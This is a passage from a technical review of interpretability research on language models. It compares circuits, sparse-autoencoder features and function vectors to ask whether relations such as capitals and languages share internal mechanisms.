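The use of language in every prompt doesn't seem to explain the overlap either. When Hanna and colleagues added two tasks without ordinary language, simple arithmetic and repeating a random token, the circuits for these tasks overlapped with the formal ones by 0.09 on average.

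Cross-task faithfulness separated the groups better. When the researchers clustered the tasks by which circuits worked on them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The division was even clearer when they built circuits from whole components or individual neurons instead of connections.

This is reasonable evidence that formal tasks have more in common with each other than with functional ones, but weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because a median of 0.11 means a typical formal circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task. Hanna and colleagues also warn that cross-task faithfulness may be high because a circuit leaves out components that oppose the right answer. They select each circuit by the absolute size of the effects on its own task, which keeps in components that oppose that task's answer but may leave out components that oppose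 another task's answer.

### The same sum in numerals and in words

Circuits might also overlap because their prompts contain the same words. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested this in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* by varying a task's form and its operation separately, in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model had to calculate "2 * 1 + 3". In another, it had to calculate "two times one plus three" and answer in words. In a third, it had to write "2 * 1 + 3" in words without calculating anything.

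The two calculation circuots had relatively high overlap and similar patterns of cross-task faithfulness, even though their symbols differed. The circuits for calculating and spelling out the same expression were not especially similar. The operation therefore seems to matter more than the symbols. The wording of the request may also matter, since both calculation prompts began with "The answer to" and the spelling prompt began with "The spelled-out form of".

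Kisako and colleagues also looked for a mechanism that language and arithmetic might share. Both have nested structure, so they compared the circuit for deciding which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first with the circuit for identifying which word heads the smallest phrase in "many students study". Neither circuit worked well on the other's task. In general, arithmetic circuits overlapped little with linguistic ones and had low faithfulness on linguistic tasks.

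The size of the circuits affected some results. The main comparison kept the top 2.5% of connections for every task, which prevents a large circuit from having an advantage but may give a simple task more connections than it needs. In Llama-3.1-8B, the spelling circuit did fairly well on calculation, and Kisako and colleagues think it probably contained connections that spelling doesn't need. When they gave each task in Qwen3-8B the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 85%, cross-task scores fell, especially for the two spelling circuits, but the separation between arithmetic and language remained.

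They are cautious about inferring that the mechanisms are independent, because a few important connections could serve several tasks without changing the overlap much. The study also used only EAP-IG to find circuits, so its results may depend on that method.

### Circuits that damage every task

In the study mentioned at the start, Li and Subramani removed circuits to see what else would stop working, which none of the comparisons above did. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, the names task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions.

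They first scored every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 examples of each task and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its examples. A circuit is consistent if most of its components recur from one example to the next. They then repeated this with individual neurons, the internal units of an MLP block. To check that their results didn't depend on EAP-IG, they also used relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with a modified one that tracks how much each part contributed to the output.

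The second column gives the median share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit. The other columns give the average specificity gap in percentage points, first when the researchers set the removed activations to zero and then when they replaced them with an average.

| Units and method | Recurring within a task | Gap, zero | Gap, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
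| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Component circuits were consistent but not specific. The larger RelP gap came almost entirely from the two Gemma 2 models, where it was about 13 points, compared with between −1.0 and 1.1 points in the other three models.

Removing components that belonged to only one of two circuits didn't harm only that circuit's task either. For most circuits, removing them harmed other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, or more. Addition was the exception, as the components found only in its circuit accounted for 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

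The small gap under EAP-IG is less surprising given what the circuits contained. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, and each example's circuit contained 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Two circuits of that size made up entirely of MLP blocks would share at least 22 of them, an overlap of at least 0.85 regardless of the tasks. Without most of its MLP blocks, a model will probably fail at almost any task. The result therefore shows that these circuits can't isolate a task, but it doesn't show that the model lacks task-specific components.

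Li and Subramani also looked at the three attention heads that belonged to all six circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. One mostly attended to the marker at the beginning of the text. Another, head 15.18, directed 34% of its attention to the digits in the addition task and 47% to the names in the names task. This head may have a general role in reading the relevant words. If so, the capitals and languages relations would probably both use it, but so would addition.

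They raise the same doubt about earlier comparisons, including the 78% overlap between the names and colours tasks. The doubt applies less to Merullo and colleagues' other evidence, because they also traced what the shared heads did.

### Two methods, two circuits

The choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. For the same task in the same model, the circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, and RelP's circuits for different tasks overlapped by about 0.38.

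Some of the overlap between tasks must reflect what a method tends to select. EAP-IG favoured MLP blocks and drew more on early layers than RelP did. A researcher who found the capital circuit with one method and the language circuit with the other could conclude that they were separate when they weren't. Using one method for both avoids this error, but its selection biases will make any two circuits look more alike, so the researcher could conclude that separate circuits are shared. It is safest to compare the circuits under each method separately and trust only the conclusions that hold under both.

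### Specific neurons and features that rarely recur

Neuron circuits had the opposite weakness to component circuits. Ablating them damaged their own task far more than others, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belonged to the task's circuit. This makes a low overlap between two relations hard to interpret. Before concluding that capitals and languages use different neurons, a researcher should find separate circuits for two halves of the capital prompts. If those overlap just as little, the low overlap between capitals and languages is weak evidence that they use different neurons.

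Neurons may also be the wrong units, because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Li and Subramani therefore repeated the experiment in Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. The table gives averages over the six tasks, with the gap as a share of the model's original accuracy.

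| Units in Gemma 2 2B | Recurring within a task | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

Feature circuits had a tenth as many units as neuron circuits and were about as specific, but they were only slightly more consistent. Most of the improvement in consistency came from addition. Dictionaries four times as large didn't help on the three tasks the researchers retested.

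The names task shows why consistency can mislead. Removing the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left the model's accuracy at 100%, but removing the most important features for each example made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name change from one example to the next. Feature circuits for two relations with the same template could therefore overlap without containing the features that produce either answer.

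### When overlap is informative

Overlap between two relations' circuits is useful evidence of a shared mechanism when the circuits overlap much more with each other than either does with the circuits for unrelated tasks. The invented results below would meet this standard. One of the control tasks, finding opposites, uses the same template as the capital prompts ("The … of … is").

| Circuit (invented results) | Overlap with capital circuit | Faithfulness on capitals | Capital accuracy lost without it |
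|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 1.00 | 0.90 | 70 points |
| Language | 0.43 | 0.75 | 60 points |
| Opposite | 0.09 | 0.08 | 12 points |
| Addition | 0.07 | 0.03 | 9 points |
| Verb agreement | 0.08 | 0.04 | 9 points |

The specificity gap against the three control tasks is 70 − 10 = 60 points. Including the language circuit in the average lowers the gap to 47.5 points, because sharing between capitals and languages counts against specificity. If every relation in a study used one mechanism, the gap would be close to zero, as it would if the circuits contained only general components. The researcher therefore needs unrelated tasks to tell these cases apart, and should report the damage from each circuit as well as the average.

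The language circuit should also pass the test in reverse, with language questions failing when the capital circuit is missing. All the circuits should be similar in size, and the pattern should hold under a second method. If the circuits consist of connections, these results would support much of the **same route** claim, but not the **same computation** claim.

The closest real example in Li and Subramani's results is the pair of science tasks, whose neuron circuits had overlaps between 0.35 and 0.56. No other pair of tasks exceeded 0.19. The questions about colours were also multiple-choice, so the format alone can't explain the difference. But the two science tasks come from the same benchmark and differ mainly in difficulty, so they are more like two samples of one task than two relations.

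## Sparse features as evidence, and what they miss

The circuits for two relations can share a head that carries different information for each. To find out what the head carries, researchers need units that are smaller than heads and easier to interpret than neurons. Many use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to find such units.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation x from one layer and position and rewrites it in four steps.

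1. The encoder gives every feature in the dictionary a score. For feature j, the score is eⱼ · (x − b_pre) + bⱼ, where eⱼ is a learned vector, b_pre is a constant vector and bⱼ is a constant number.
2. A selection rule turns most of the scores into zeros. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest positive scores, and other types keep every score above zero or above a learned threshold. The surviving scores are the features' coefficients, zⱼ.
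3. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction dⱼ by its coefficient and adds up the results, so the reconstruction is x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b_dec, where b_dec is another constant vector.
4. Whatever the sum leaves out, x − x̂, is the reconstruction error.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the squared error, sometimes with a penalty for using too many features. Researchers work out what each feature means only after training, by looking at the texts that activate it.

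Suppose an activation is x = (4, 3, 1), and the features along its three axes stand for France, capital cities and "a fact about a country". If the encoder's scores are exactly 4, 3 and 1, then with k = 2 the reconstruction is (4, 3, 0) and the error is (0, 0, 1). The error's squared length is only 1/26 of the activation's, or about 4%, but a prompt about the language of France would probably share the missing feature.

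Real dictionaries are much larger. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examines public SAEs for Pythia-70M that select 16 of 32,768 features at each position. The SAEs at layers 3 and 4 leave 12.5% and 14.8% of the activation variance unexplained.

### Tracing effects from feature to feature

Researchers can estimate how a feature in one layer affects a feature in the next from the model's derivatives. If J is the Jacobian of the layers in between,

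effect of feature i on the score of feature j ≈ zᵢ · (eⱼ · J dᵢ)

If the France feature has a coefficient of 4 and the part in brackets is 0.5, removing the feature should lower the later score by about 2. Marks and colleagues (2025) used first-order estimates like this to find feature circuits, whose units are features instead of heads or neurons.

A related tool, the transcoder, takes the vector that enters an MLP block and predicts the block's output as a sum of a few features, so a researcher can use it in place of the block's neurons. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes how their team at Anthropic used transcoders to build attribution graphs. The nodes of an attribution graph are the features active on a single prompt, and its connections represent each feature's influence on later ones.

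Any connection between two token positions must pass through attention heads. Kamath and colleagues calculate how much each head contributes to it. For a source feature s and a target feature t in the next layer,

head's contribution = z_s · z_t · A · (d_s W_V W_O · d_t)

where A is the head's attention from the target's position to the source's. To keep the number of possible paths manageable, they use SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each connection passes through only one layer of heads.

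A head score can't show which features a head carries. A head that matters equally for capitals and languages might carry the same France feature in both prompts, or it might copy something about Paris in one and something about French in the other. The features it connects would distinguish these two cases.

### Four relations between words

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp looked for features of synonymy, antonymy, hypernymy and hyponymy in Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. They took 1,000 word pairs for each relation from WordNet, a database of English words, along with 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put the pairs into neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B", then trained a linear probe on SAE features to identify the relation. Out of 32,768 features, they selected those with the largest probe weights for each relation, 256 in Llama and 296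 in the smaller models.

They used these features in two tests. To test sufficiency, they inserted a relation's features into the activations for unrelated pairs and checked whether the probe now chose that relation. To test necessity, they set the features to zero in pairs that did have the relation. Both tests measure the change in a margin:

margin = logit of the relation − highest logit among the other three relations

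These logits come from the probe. If it gives antonymy a logit of 3 and synonymy, the closest rival, a logit of 1, the margin is 2. If removing the antonymy features lowers the antonymy logit to 0.5 and leaves synonymy at 1, the margin becomes −0.5 and the probe's answer changes to synonymy.

The table gives the results for Llama at the layer with the largest effect. The second column is a net change, and the last column is in standardised units.

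| Relation | Unrelated pairs moved to the relation | Related pairs no longer recognised after removal | Change in margin after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 66% | 24% | −0.35 |
| Antonymy | 79% | 62% | −0.49 |
| Hypernymy | 69% | 35% | −0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 75% | 41% | −0.94 |

The effects were much smaller in GPT-2, where no figure in the first two columns exceeded 14%, and were unstable in Pythia. In Llama, the sufficiency effect also depended on the wording, averaging 72% across relations with the original sentences but 48% with the new sentence "A occurs with B".

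Diera and Scherp conclude that Llama encodes hypernymy redundantly, across many features, and hyponymy in a more compact set. The margins support this, but the probe stopped recognising the two relations at fairly similar rates (35% and 41%), so the contrast depends on which measure is used.

A more basic limit, which Diera and Scherp acknowledge, is that they measured all these effects on the probe, not on the model's output. They selected the features because the probe gave them large weights, so changing them was almost certain to affect the probe. Changing an equal number of random features, as a control, had less than a tenth of the effect, but random features would usually have smaller weights. The experiment doesn't show that Llama uses the selected features to produce an antonym or a category.

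The study also doesn't report how many features the relations share. Two random sets of 256 features from this dictionary would share two on average, so a much larger overlap between hypernymy and hyponymy would at least suggest that the probe reads some of the same information for both.

### Feature groups that redirect an answer

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, measured the model's answers. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The capital city of China is", each after three solved examples, and took the five most active features at every token in every layer. They connected two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt had a correlation above 0.9. They then discarded features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. Some of the remaining connected groups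 corresponded to a country or a word, and others to a relation.

Deng and colleagues tried to redirect answers by setting the features in one group to zero and amplifying those in another. With a prompt about the language of China, replacing the China group with the Nigeria group produced "English", and replacing the language group with the capital group produced "Beijing". The table shows how often such changes gave the intended answer.

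| Task | Country or word replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency or language of a country | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation into Spanish, French or German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changes to a verb, such as its past tense or antonym | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The relation groups were nearly the same across countries and translated words. For example, the language groups from the China and Nigeria prompts differed by only a few connections. Some of this consistency could come from the prompts' shared template, but the groups also worked in the redirection tests, which used different wording.

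Changes to verbs were less regular. Redirection worked best with a separate group for each combination of verb and relation. Even then, replacing the relation alone never made the model give a synonym, an antonym or the past tense, and replacing the verb as well produced the intended synonym only 2% of the time. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may matter more for these relations.

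The country groups are the best evidence of sharing between relations. The main China group was identical in the capital and currency prompts. Deng and colleagues kept only the features that a country's groups had in common across relations, so the Nigeria group probably doesn't encode the name of Nigeria's capital or language. Yet replacing one country's group with another's gave the right answer for the second country for 98% of capitals, 93% of currencies and 96% of languages. The three relations therefore seem to use the same representation of the country. The relation groups were distinct and mostly in the later layers, so the model may process that representation differently for each relation.

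Removing a group gave a similar result. Without the China group, the model's most likely answer to the capital prompt changed from Beijing to Madrid, so it still named a capital. Without the capital group, it no longer had a clear answer.

The study covered only ten countries, and the researchers selected the groups partly by hand. Removing the groups for country facts had no effect on the verb tasks, but removing the verb groups reduced accuracy on country facts from 100% to 73%, so some groups were not very specific. The method may also exclude what the relations share. In preliminary experiments, removing the frequently active features made the model's output incoherent, and a processing step common to all relations could depend on those features.

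Deng and colleagues also replaced only the most influential feature in each group. This redirected country facts 75% to 83% of the time, compared with 90% to 96% when they replaced the whole group. Researchers who compare relations one feature at a time may therefore miss part of a shared representation.

### What decides where a head attends

Ordinary attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. This makes the effect of one feature on another easy to calculate, but the graphs don't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. Kamath and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show why the model copied that word. The graphs for two relations could likewise both connect "France" to "is"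 even if different features made the head attend to "France".

One partial solution is to train an SAE on the output of an attention layer. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary experiments at Anthropic in which the resulting features were broadly interpretable. But the features weren't tied to particular heads, and they didn't help explain how attention patterns form.

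Jermyn and colleagues preferred multi-token transcoders, in which each feature moves between positions using its own weighted mixture of the heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the transcoder usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also trained an SAE jointly on attention values from two layers, and it needed about half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. These results suggest that models spread some information across several heads and layers, so comparing relations head by head could miss a route the relations share.

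*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) replaces each attention layer with thousands of smaller units, each of which writes along a single direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer of 32 heads becomes about 32,000 units, of which only 128 are active at a time. For the prompt "36+62=", three units carried the first number to the end of the prompt. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and 36 is the only number that meets all three conditions.

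About a quarter of the units were spread across several original heads. Two relations could therefore use the same head but different units, or share a unit that no single head contains. However, groups of units share their query and key weights, so the method separates what a head writes more finely than where it attends.

Kamath and colleagues address the choice of position directly. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, and each comes from a residual-stream vector that an SAE can write as a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums gives

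score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢ W_Q · dⱼ W_K) / √d + remaining terms

where zᵢ is a coefficient at the position that attends and z′ⱼ is one at the position it attends to. The remaining terms involve constants and reconstruction errors. Each term of the double sum shows how much one pair of features contributes to the attention score. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also divides attention scores between interpretable components.

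When the prompt asks in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), Haiku answers "grand" (big). Kamath and colleagues found that "opposite" features at the end of the prompt helped determine where the relevant heads attended. When they suppressed these features, the model gave synonyms of "petit" instead. This is evidence that the heads' attention depends on information about the relation as well as on the word "petit".

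Features can also add evidence when two tasks share heads. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found "concordance heads", which attended more from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and "discordance heads", which attended more when they didn't. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

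The same heads also seemed to check sums. For the question "18+5=23?", the features involved concerned the number 5 and numbers 5 apart. A head score would show only that questions about bananas and sums use the same heads, while the features suggest that the heads perform a general comparison on different content. Kamath and colleagues call this conclusion preliminary, and the evidence about sums comes from attention patterns and attributions, not from interventions like those on the banana prompt.

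The method doesn't completely explain attention either. A head divides its attention among positions, so a high score at one word has to be compared with the scores at all the others. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. In the "Aunt Sally" example, they also had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, probably because other heads compensated when only a few were changed.

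### A shared mechanism without clean features

An SAE can fail to isolate a relation even when other methods recover it almost perfectly. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, studies a two-layer, attention-only transformer. The model reads artificial facts, each with an entity, a relation and a second entity, then answers a question that names a relation and the first entity.

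*Investigating Relational Composition*, an account by one of the project's members, gives more detail. One head in the first layer writes an address for each fact, and another writes the answer. The heads in the second layer find the address that matches the question and copy the answer stored there. The address is approximately a sum:

address ≈ μ + u_entity + v_relation

Here μ is the same for every fact, u depends only on the entity, and v depends only on the relation. This formula explained 99.8% of the variance among the average addresses for 1,000 entity-relation pairs. Linear probes identified the pair with 100% accuracy. When the researchers moved the queried address to a different fact and corrupted the original one, the average logit gap between the two facts' answers changed from 24.46 in favour of the right answer to 24.49 against it.

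The second-layer heads matched the question to the right fact in every test prompt, whatever the relation, so the relations in this model seem to share a mechanism. Yet SAEs with 1,024 features, eight of them active at a time, didn't recover the addresses cleanly, even though the model kept its full accuracy when it used their reconstructions. In the residual stream after the first layer, the features that best detected each answer had an average F1 score of 0.958, where 1 is perfect, but those that best detected each entity-relation pair averaged only 0.195.

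The score for pairs is less damaging than it looks, because if the address is a sum, a good dictionary should have one feature for the entity and another for the relation, and doesn't need one for the pair. Suppose each entity appears equally often with ten relations. A perfect entity feature would be active for every occurrence of a given pair that includes the entity, but only one in ten of its activations would belong to that pair, so its F1 score for the pair would be 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18.

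The failure to recover the separate parts is more serious. At the output of the head that writes the address, the best features averaged 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations, although probes at the same point identified both perfectly. The model is far simpler than a language model, and the SAEs trained on it had only 1,024 features, so it isn't clear how often larger SAEs fail in this way. But this example shows that the lack of a clean relation feature doesn't rule out a shared mechanism.

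*Order by Scale* reports a different problem in another small attention-only transformer, which encodes order through the relative size of two vectors. In a made-up example, item A has the vector (1, 0) and item B has (0, 1). The model could represent "A before B" as 2A + B = (2, 1) and "B before A" as A + 2B = (1, 2). An SAE with one feature per item would have the same two features active in both cases, with only their coefficients differing, so researchers who compared lists of active features would miss the relation. *Order by Scale* leaves the search for this kind of encoding in large language models to future work.

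### The same activations, different dictionaries

The features also depend on choices unrelated to the model under study, such as the size of the dictionary. As Paulo and Belrose (2025) explain in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a larger SAE may replace one feature with several more specific ones. A small dictionary might have one feature for facts about countries, while a larger one has separate features for capitals and languages. The capital and language relations would then share a feature in the small dictionary but not in the larger one, although the model is the same. A specific feature can also take the place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for "lion" may activate on "lion" instead of a feature for words that start with L.

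The features an SAE finds also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data and changed only these weights. For an MLP block in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, only 30% of the features in one SAE had a close match in a second. Across nine SAEs for a block in Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no close match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, so a clear description of a feature isn't evidence that another SAE would find it.

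Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a more optimistic interpretation in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 30% above, because their dictionaries were smaller and their rule for a match was looser. Removing the stable features also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

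Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered similar directions in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the SAEs often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. They also built new SAEs from the most stable features of many runs, and after brief further training these explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. A researcher comparing relations could therefore use only stable features, or compare the directions that a group of features covers. However, the unstable features tended to respond to rare surface patterns such as parts of words, so using only stable features could exclude some that are relevant to relations that depend on word form.

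The cutoff in a TopK SAE is another source of instability, because a tiny change in scores can switch a feature on or off. With k = 16, if the sixteenth-highest score is 0.50, a feature that scores 0.49 has a coefficient of zero, but a tiny change could bring it to about 0.50. Li set one feature at a time to zero in five public pairs of SAEs and found that this changed which features the next layer's SAE selected in 74% to 89% of cases. Ordinary attribution graphs miss these changes because they keep the original selection. Li's alternative, the margin graph, applies the predicted change to every score and then selects the top features again. For one pair in Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error in the predicted coefficients from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

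Better predictions of the features didn't lead to better predictions of the model's output. Li put both sets of predicted coefficients into the model and compared the effect on subject-verb agreement with the true effect. The average error was 0.285 logits for the margin graph and 0.146 for the ordinary graph, while predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237. This happened because Li's test left out the change in the reconstruction error, which cancels part of the effect of features entering or leaving the selection.

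An explanation based only on features may be incomplete, because part of the relevant computation may pass through the error. Kamath and colleagues include the error as separate nodes in their graphs, which keeps the missing information visible but doesn't explain it. In a multiple-choice example, error nodes prevented them from learning how the model had formed its "correct answer" features.

The cutoff also makes different SAEs look less alike. Li expressed each feature of one SAE as a combination of features from another, trained from different starting weights, and used these combinations to rebuild the first SAE's attribution graph. This recovered 85% of the graph's squared size with all of the second SAE's features, but 47% with only the selected ones. Much of this loss came from features that narrowly missed selection, since restoring the tenth of unselected features closest to the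 cutoff recovered 73% of it.

*AlignSAE* (2025) addresses missing relations by adding one feature per relation to the dictionary and training it with labels. Each relation then has a fixed location, which could be useful for interventions. But the SAE becomes more like a probe, because the researcher decides in advance which relations to separate. Separate labelled features for capitals and languages wouldn't show that the model uses separate mechanisms for them.

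### What a shared feature shows

If a feature is active for two relations, a direction the SAE has learned is probably present in both. By itself, this is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a France feature should also be active in "France won the match", and a feature for city names might be active only because both answers are cities. Removing or amplifying the feature should change the answers to both relations and have less effect on control prompts with the same wording or type of answer. If the feature passes these tests, and similar features from other SAEs do too, it supports the claim of **same representation**.

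Connections between features can also support much of the **same route** claim, if the same heads carry the feature to the same later features for both relations. This would be stronger evidence than matching head scores, because it would show what the heads carry. It still wouldn't establish the **same computation** claim, because the later features might lead to different processing, some of which might take place in the reconstruction error.

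Failing to find a shared feature is much weaker evidence that the mechanisms are separate. The SAE may have split a shared feature into several, or left it just below the cutoff. Even a perfect dictionary might contain no shared feature if the model applies one operation to different content, as the concordance heads seem to do with colours and numbers. A researcher should compare the encoder scores as well as the selected features, repeat the analysis with other dictionaries, and test whether a direction learned on one relation affects the other. If these checks reveal sharing in a known case but not between the two relations, that is better evidence that the relations use separate representations, though the same operation might still act on both.

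## Moving a state from one relation or prompt to another

Most of the comparisons so far are between what each relation uses in its own prompts. The transfer test introduced at the start moves a state from one relation's prompt into another's to check whether the answer changes as it should if the relations share a computation. It is therefore the most direct test of the **same computation** claim.

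### What the answer should become

The claim can take two forms. The model might have one general operation for looking up facts about countries, with a setting that determines whether it finds a capital or a language. Moving the setting should then change which relation the model computes. Or the model might form a state that depends only on the country, not on the relation, and moving that state should change only the country.

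In the example from the start, a researcher moves a state from "The capital of France is" into "The language of Italy is", which the model normally completes with "Italian".

| Answer after the patch | What the state probably carried |
|---|---|
| Rome | The setting "capital", which the model applied to Italy |
| French | The country, for which the model then found the language |
| Paris | A finished answer, or both the setting and the country |
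| Italian | Nothing that the model uses at that point |

"Rome" and "French" are the informative results. Neither is the answer to either prompt, so the patch can't simply have copied it.

If two relations share a state, some patches should also change nothing. When both prompts are about Italy, moving the state from the capital prompt into the other prompt should leave the output as "Italian". The output would also stay the same if the model didn't use that state, so the researcher also needs to show that a state from a prompt about France changes the output to "French".

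Even the answer "Rome" doesn't show that the relations share an operation. The setting might select between two separate procedures, one for capitals and one for languages, in which case the relations share only the way the model stores the request. To show a shared operation, the researcher also has to find out which parts of the model read the setting.

### Moving the whole request

*Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) patched the residual stream between prompts that each contained a text and a request. It moved the vector at the last token of one prompt into a second prompt with a different text and request. When the patch was at intermediate layers, the model answered the first prompt's request using the second prompt's text. In one case, patching before layer 13 left the second prompt's answer unchanged, and patching after layer 27 mostly produced the first prompt's finished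 answer.

Patching the residual stream to move a request from one prompt to another worked in 98 of 106 combinations of task and model, where success meant that the predicted answer had a normalised probability of at least 70%. It also worked between different question templates. The models therefore seem to store a request in a form that they can apply to new content. But like other residual-stream patches, the patch couldn't show which heads had written the request or whether different requests led to the same later processing.

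Analogies provide weaker evidence of a similar kind. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) found that when models failed, information about the relation was missing from the middle and upper layers. Patching hidden states at critical positions helped to some extent. This suggests that the models need the information, but partly repairing a failure is less specific evidence than redirecting an answer.

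### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (*Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, 2023) looked for the heads that carry the request. Each prompt listed example pairs, such as hot/cold and big/small, followed by a new word, so the model had to infer the relation from the examples. They scored each head in four steps.

1. Run the model on many prompts for relation t and average head h's output at the last token. Call this average ā(h, t).
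2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer show a relation, and record the probability of the right answer.
3. Run the shuffled prompt again with the head's output set to ā(h, t). The increase in probability is the head's causal indirect effect (CIE).
4. Average the effect over the shuffled prompts for each relation, then over relations, to get the average indirect effect (AIE).

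As formulas,

CIE = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, output of h set to ā(h, t)) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

AIE(h) = average over relations t of [average over shuffled prompts of CIE]

The function vector for a relation is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads:

v(t) = Σ ā(h, t), over the heads h with the highest AIE

Every relation uses the same set of heads (ten in GPT-J), but each relation has its own vector. A high average indirect effect (AIE) alone doesn't show that a head serves many relations. For example, a hypothetical head that adds 0.06 to the probability for each of six relations has an AIE of 0.06, but so does one that adds 0.36 for capitals and nothing for the other five. Todd and colleagues therefore also examined the effects task by task, and they describe the selected heads as influential across many tasks.

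They then added each vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including capitals, antonyms and plurals. It covers only questions the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model | Shuffled examples | With the vector | No examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
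| GPT-NeoX | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase like "When I think of the word 'hot', it usually means", GPT-J gave an antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it.

A function vector might only make the right type of answer more likely. When Todd and colleagues passed the capital vector through the unembedding matrix, the top words were city names such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. To test this, they built substitute vectors that favoured the same 100 words in the same proportions. The substitute for capitals scored 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the real vector, so much of the real vector's effect could come from the answer type. The substitute for antonyms scored only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%, so the antonym vector must carry something that its most likely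 words don't capture.

Some vectors also combine by addition. Given a list of countries, GPT-J had to name the capital of the last one. Todd and colleagues built a vector for this from three others:

last capital = first capital + last copy − first copy

where "first copy" means repeating the first item in the list. The combined vector scored 60%, while ten worked examples scored 32%. This suggests that choosing an item and finding its capital are separate settings. The same method scored only 7% for antonyms, so it doesn't apply to every relation.

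These results are good evidence that several relations use the same heads to deliver the request. They are weaker evidence that the relations share the steps that follow. The vectors lost most of their effect when Todd and colleagues added them in late layers, so the layers in between must process them further, and that processing could differ for each relation. Function vectors also don't work equally well in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that effective vectors came mainly from the colon just before an answer, and that they failed to make Gemma 3 models perform a task without examples.

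### The same relation in different formats

If a relation has one setting, that setting should stay the same when the question's format changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this in four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms, categories, and causes and effects. It presented each relation as example pairs in English, example pairs in another language, and multiple-choice questions.

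They selected one set of heads by AIE, as Todd and colleagues had, and another by how consistently each head represents a relation. For the second set, they measured the similarity between a head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They calculated the rank correlation between these similarities and a table with 1 for pairs that share a relation and 0 for the rest. A head scores highly if its outputs are alike whenever the relation is the same, even if the prompt formats differ. A concept vector is the sum of the top heads' outputs.

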